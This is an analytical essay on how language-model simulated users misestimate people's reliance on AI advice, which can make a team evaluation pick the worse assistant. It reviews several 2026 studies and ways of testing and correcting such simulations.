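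As of early December 2026, no language-model simulated user appears to have had the same training. *CustomerSim* (2026) comes close with simulated shoppers. Ordinary models often accepted recommendations that didn't meet the shopper's stated requirements, while a trained model consistently rejected them. But consistently rejecting them isn't necessarily realistic, since a real shopper may give way on a requirement or forget it.

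The two approaches could be combined. Chen suggests that a separate model of customers' willingness could control how cooperative a simulated customer is. For overreliance, a small model trained on human decisions could choose whether the user accepts, checks or rejects each piece of advice, and a language model could write the matching message. Acceptance rates should then match people's on tasks like those in the training data. But to predict the effect of a new warning label, the small model would need data from people who had seen similar labels.

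## How do wrong reliance rates distort a team evaluation, and how can they be caught?

A simulated user that follows advice too often or too rarely can lead a developer to choose the worse of two assistants. A short formula for the team's accuracy shows when this happens.

Take questions with one right answer, and an assistant that is right with probability $a$. When it is right, the user follows it with probability $c$ and gets the question right. When it is wrong, the user follows it with probability $w$ and gets the question wrong. A user who rejects wrong advice still has to find the right answer, and does so with probability $h$. The team's accuracy is then

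$$T = a\,c + (1-a)(1-w)\,h$$

Here $c$ and $w$ are the acceptance rates written $A$ and $O$ above, and setting $h = 1$ gives the earlier formula for two-option questions.

Suppose assistant A is right 80% of the time and sounds equally sure when it is wrong, so people follow 90% of its wrong answers. Assistant B is right only 76% of the time but signals doubt, so people follow 30% of its wrong answers. They follow 90% of the right answers from either, and $h$ is 0.6. The team scores are

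$$T_A = 0.80 \times 0.9 + 0.20 \times 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.732$$

$$T_B = 0.76 \times 0.9 + 0.24 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.785$$

Two simulated users now take the same test. One accepts every answer, while the other is sceptical and accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whichever assistant gives them.

| | With assistant A | With assistant B | Better assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.2% | 78.5% | B |
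| Simulated user that accepts everything | 80.0% | 76.0% | A |
| Sceptical simulated user | 81.6% | 79.9% | A |

Both simulated users pick the wrong assistant. The one that accepts everything only reproduces each assistant's own accuracy, so the team evaluation adds nothing to an ordinary benchmark. The sceptical one behaves much as people do with B, but A misleads it less easily than it misleads them. If the developer saves real participants for the last of Kulveit and colleagues' three tiers, those participants may never test B.

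A simulated user can choose the better assistant without matching people exactly. If it followed 30% of B's wrong answers, as people do, it would choose B as long as it followed more than 46% of A's. The gap between the two rates would only need to exceed 16 points, whereas people's gap is 60. Following too many or too few wrong answers also does little harm if the error is the same for both assistants. A simulated user that followed 80% of A's wrong answers and 20% of B's, ten points too few each time, would score 74.4% with A and 79.9% with B.

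The formula also shows how little the team score reacts to wrong reliance rates. If a simulated user's rates differ from people's by $\Delta c$ and $\Delta w$, its score is off by

$$\Delta T = a\,\Delta c - (1-a)\,h\,\Delta w$$

If a simulated user followed assistant A's wrong advice 50 percentage points less often than people do, the score would rise by only 6 points. An error of 7.5 percentage points in how often it follows right advice would change the score by as much.

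The model's own knowledge can distort the comparison through $h$. Suppose a simulated user follows advice exactly as people do, but finds the right answer 95% of the time after rejecting a wrong one. It scores 73.9% with A and 84.4% with B, which ranks the assistants correctly but makes B's advantage nearly twice as large as it is with people.

Wrong reliance rates also hide what needs fixing. When people use assistant A, 67% of the team's mistakes happen because the person accepted a wrong answer. With the sceptical simulated user, the figure is 22%, so a developer might see little reason to make A less persuasive when it is wrong.

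### Changing the simulated user in a real test

Seshadri and colleagues provide the best evidence that the choice of simulated user affects measured success. They kept GPT-4o as the customer-service agent on the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a spread of about 9 points.

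People then played the customer on 18 of the tasks. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent had succeeded in half of its attempts at these tasks, and with participants in the United States it succeeded in 45.2%. These averages are close, but the differences were larger on some tasks and went in both directions. On the three tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the three where it had succeeded in three runs out of five, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

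Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. They picked tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and some of those failures must have been bad luck. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time.

The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of attempts) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), so no single simulated success rate can match both.

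Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human customers, matched for difficulty, and judged who caused each failure.

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | Human customers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who read only the simulated failures would blame the agent for about twice as many failures as one who read only the human failures. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the human failures to ambiguity, misunderstandings and customers who only partly followed the instructions. They did not record how often customers accepted something false, so we can't tell how much overreliance contributed.

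*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) comes closer to measuring reliance, because its assistants make proposals that a simulated user can accept or decline. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the assistant, a user simulated by the same model accepted 49.5% of its proposals, while users simulated by GPT-5-mini or the small Qwen 3 4B accepted about 80%. Yet the four assistants ranked in the same order with all three simulated users. Similarly, in a 60-task test in *HAS-Bench* (2026), help from a simulated person improved the agents' results whichever model played the person, though by varying amounts.

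These results suggest that comparisons between assistants can hold even when the absolute levels are far off. But neither comparison was checked against real users, and simulated users can agree on a wrong answer, as in the constructed example, where two simulated users with opposite faults both prefer A.

Different models also often share errors. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 opinion-survey questions as people from 12 countries, and 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all six. Running a test with several simulated users can reveal that a result is fragile, but because their errors may be shared, agreement between them is weak evidence that people would behave the same way.

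Realistic conversations don't rule out the problem either. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* introduced favouritism toward selected agents, which substantially changed those agents' scores and ranks but hardly changed measures based on the conversations.

### Can the effects be right when the answers are wrong?

Two large studies disagree about whether simulated people provide the effect match that a choice between assistants depends on.

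*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the more encouraging result. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked with four versions of a chatbot and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's demographic details and written preferences, and ranked the same four versions. The simulated users' overall strength of preference for each version correlated with people's at 0.98 when the simulated users held their own conversations, and at 0.99 when they read the participants' conversations. In the second case, the simulated users reversed people's order of the top two versions, but people's rankings didn't clearly separate those two.

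The simulated users were much worse at predicting individual preferences. After their own conversations, they picked the participant's favourite version 32% of the time, where chance would give 25%. Kirk and colleagues estimated a ceiling by comparing each participant's ratings with the same participant's rankings, which agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also ranked the version listed first as the best in 45% of trials and the version listed last in 7%. This bias largely averaged out because the researchers had randomised the order, but it would have distorted the result of a test that always listed the new assistant second.

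Li and Ji (2026) are less hopeful in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 climate change interventions, such as a message about scientific consensus, or none. Small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic predicted each person's beliefs, support for policies and willingness to work on a task that led to trees being planted.

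The language models predicted individual answers almost as well as ordinary regression models. But their estimates of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the realism of the language models' answers barely correlated with the accuracy of their effect estimates (rank correlation 0.10).

Choosing a prompt for its realism can make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji found that showing the models answers from similar people gave the most realistic individual answers for all three models, but increased the error in the estimated effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku on the tree-planting task, that error rose from 8 points to 44. Prompting the models to reason from a person's values to their actions reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations,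 but did not consistently make individual answers more realistic.

PRISM-X and Li and Ji's experiment conflict less than they seem to, because both show that accuracy about individual answers is a poor indicator of accuracy about differences. The simulated users in PRISM-X predicted the overall ranking well despite predicting individuals poorly, while those in Li and Ji's experiment predicted individuals fairly well but effects poorly.

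The tasks may explain why the differences were accurate in only one study. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked simulated users to compare texts in front of them, and both people and simulated users favoured longer, more specific responses. Li and Ji's models had to predict how an intervention changes what people do, and they made their largest errors on the outcome that took effort. Deciding whether to check an assistant's answer seems closer to the second task, so PRISM-X gives only limited reassurance about overreliance.

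Li and Ji's models are small and fairly old, but a newer one has shown a similar weakness. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reconstructed experiments in which people learned how many others care about climate change. People's beliefs about social norms shifted by 0.351 standard deviations, but when Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the participants, their beliefs shifted by 0.065.

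### A test with known wrong advice

None of this evidence can replace a direct test of the simulated user's reliance. A developer could run one in five steps:

1. Give people and simulated users the same questions, the same advice and the same chance to check it, with wrong advice planted in the same places. Randomise the order of answer options and assistants.
2. Record $c$, $w$ and $h$ separately for each version of the assistant, along with how often users check.
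3. Compare the levels within each version, then compare how much each rate changes between versions.
4. Score a second human sample and a few simple rules in the same way.
5. Repeat the comparison on questions and versions that played no part in choosing or adjusting the simulated user.

Wang and Hu generated artificial studies to estimate how much human samples vary by chance, but a real second sample would also reflect differences in recruitment and in how consistent each person is.

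Comparing a simulated user with simple rules shows whether it predicts people's behavior better than an easy method would. One rule might be to follow a fixed share of all advice, and another might be to predict that the change being tested has no effect. *SIMBENCH* (2025), by Hu, Baumann and colleagues, tested 45 language models on 20 sets of human data. Ten of the models were further from people's answers than a rule that gave every option the same probability.

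Shao and colleagues show how misleading a match can be without the no-effect rule. GPT-4's predictions for 156 comparisons from survey experiments correlated with the human effects at 0.81. Of these predictions, 58 passed a formal test for matching the human effect within 0.2 standard deviations, but predicting no effect for every comparison passed 72 times. GPT-4's predictions did carry some information, since they passed on 16 comparisons where the no-effect prediction failed. A simulation that ignored the treatment would be expected to do so only once or twice.

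The formal test takes account of chance. If $E$ is the simulated effect minus the human effect, $SE_E$ is the standard error of that difference, and $\delta$ is the largest error the developer can accept, the simulated user passes when

$$|E| + 1.645\,SE_E < \delta$$

The no-effect rule passes when $|b| + 1.645\,SE_b < \delta$, where $b$ is the human effect and $SE_b$ is its standard error. The developer can check this before running any simulation.

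Suppose a warning label lowers people's acceptance of wrong advice by 6 points, with a standard error of 2. If the developer tolerates an error of 10 points, the no-effect rule passes, because 6 + 3.3 is less than 10. A simulated user that ignored the label could pass too. With a tolerance of 8 points, the no-effect rule fails, and a simulated user that ignored the label would pass only about 5% of the time if the simulated effect has a standard error of 1 point.

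A standard error of 2 points requires roughly 1,250 people in each group if everyone makes one decision and about half accept the advice. Shao and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of about 136 people per group for a tolerance of 10 points and about 540 for 5 points. With fewer people, even a perfect simulated user could not pass the test. Large effects are easier to test because the no-effect rule then fails at any sensible tolerance.

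The last step matters partly because a model may have read about a published experiment during training. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) warns that success on such an experiment may not carry over to new ones. When Shao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, it recognised one of their two experiments in all 20 attempts but did not reproduce the published figure. New questions with new wrong answers avoid this problem.

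Changing the assistant also changes the test conditions. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service comparison, the ranking of simulated users by realism stayed largely the same when the agent changed. This is reassuring for choosing a simulated user, but it doesn't show that the simulated user's acceptance of wrong advice changes between agents as people's does.

### When the model imagines a different person

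A simulated user may not stay the same when it is used to compare two assistants. In a human experiment, random assignment makes the groups similar before they meet either assistant. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model fills in details about the user that its prompt leaves open, and can base them on the assistant's messages.

They give the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. If the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, the model may simulate a serious athlete. If the coach speaks more generally, it may simulate someone less active. When the less active man reports being happier with his coach, we can't tell whether that coach is better or the simulated man is easier to please.

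Lin and colleagues detect this by asking about things the assistant could not have changed, such as the user's race or citizenship. In one set of experiments, simulated users discussed a book or film with an assistant that was instructed to be either positive or negative about it. The researchers asked these questions in separate branches of the conversation and measured how far the answers differed between the two assistants:

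$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \left|P(z \mid \text{assistant A}) - P(z \mid \text{assistant B})\right|$$

If 40% of simulated users said they had a university degree after talking to A and 60% did after talking to B, the drift would be 0.2. Small samples produce some drift by chance, so a developer should compare the drift between A and B with the drift between two runs of the same assistant.

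The answers differed substantially for most of the models, though the two smallest and oldest showed little drift when discussing films. Lin and colleagues reduced the drift in many cases by having the simulated users answer further questions, adding those answers to their descriptions, and keeping them the same for both assistants. Details closely related to the topic helped most, while general ones such as income and education sometimes increased the drift at first. The estimated effect of the assistant also changed as the researchers added details, then settled, which suggests that the imagined person had been influencing the result.

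In a test of overreliance, an assistant that hedges may lead the model to imagine a more careful user, who would accept less wrong advice from any assistant. A developer could ask the simulated user how often they had used chatbots and how much they knew about the subject, then keep those details the same in every prompt. That would make the comparison between assistants fairer, but it wouldn't make the acceptance rates match people's.

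### Correcting the result with a small human sample

If a simulated user fails the test, a developer can still combine it with human data. Suppose 200 people follow 60% of the wrong advice in a set of cases. Simulated users follow 35% in the same cases and 40% in 5,000 similar ones. One corrected estimate is

$$\hat{w} = w_{\text{people}} - \lambda\,(w_{\text{sim, same cases}} - w_{\text{sim, further cases}})$$

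With $\lambda = 1$, this gives 60 − (35 − 40) = 65%. The simulated users follow wrong advice 25 points too rarely, but that error cancels because it affects both simulated figures. The remaining 5-point difference suggests that the 200 cases were slightly less persuasive than usual. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference and choose $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the simulated users provide no useful information, $\lambda$ should be close to 0, which leaves the human result nearly unchanged.

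The method requires both sets of cases to come from the same population, and its gains so far are modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have been. At that rate, a developer who had recruited 200 participants would gain about as much precision from adding simulated users as from recruiting 25 more people.

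Another approach is to use human data to learn how to convert simulated results into estimates of human ones. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, tried this on an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy. The raw simulated responses recovered only 39% of the human effect, and the conversion recovered the rest. Shao and colleagues multiplied each of GPT-4's predictions by a factor learned from the other studies, which raised the number that passed from 58 to 76.

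Persson and colleagues explain that such a conversion works only if the simulated response contains everything about the new design that would change people's responses. The sceptical simulated user doesn't meet this condition, because it follows 20% of wrong answers from each assistant, while people's rates differ by 60 points between the two. No conversion can recover that difference from two identical rates.

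The relationship between simulated and human responses also has to stay the same in the new setting. Zerhoudi estimated the models' average error on each survey answer in seven countries and subtracted it from their estimates for five others. This cut the average error in the estimated levels from 19 points to 13, but subtracting the same amount for every country left the estimated differences between countries unchanged.

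Applying a correction measured with one assistant to the other could mislead the developer. Suppose the developer tests people only with assistant A and finds that the sceptical simulated user follows wrong advice 70 percentage points less often than people do. Adding 70 points to the simulated user's rate for both assistants makes the score for A correct, at 73.2%, but lowers the score for B to 69.8%, when people would get 78.5%. The developer would still choose A, by a wider margin than before the correction, although people would do better with B. To avoid this, the developer has to test some people with assistant B as well.
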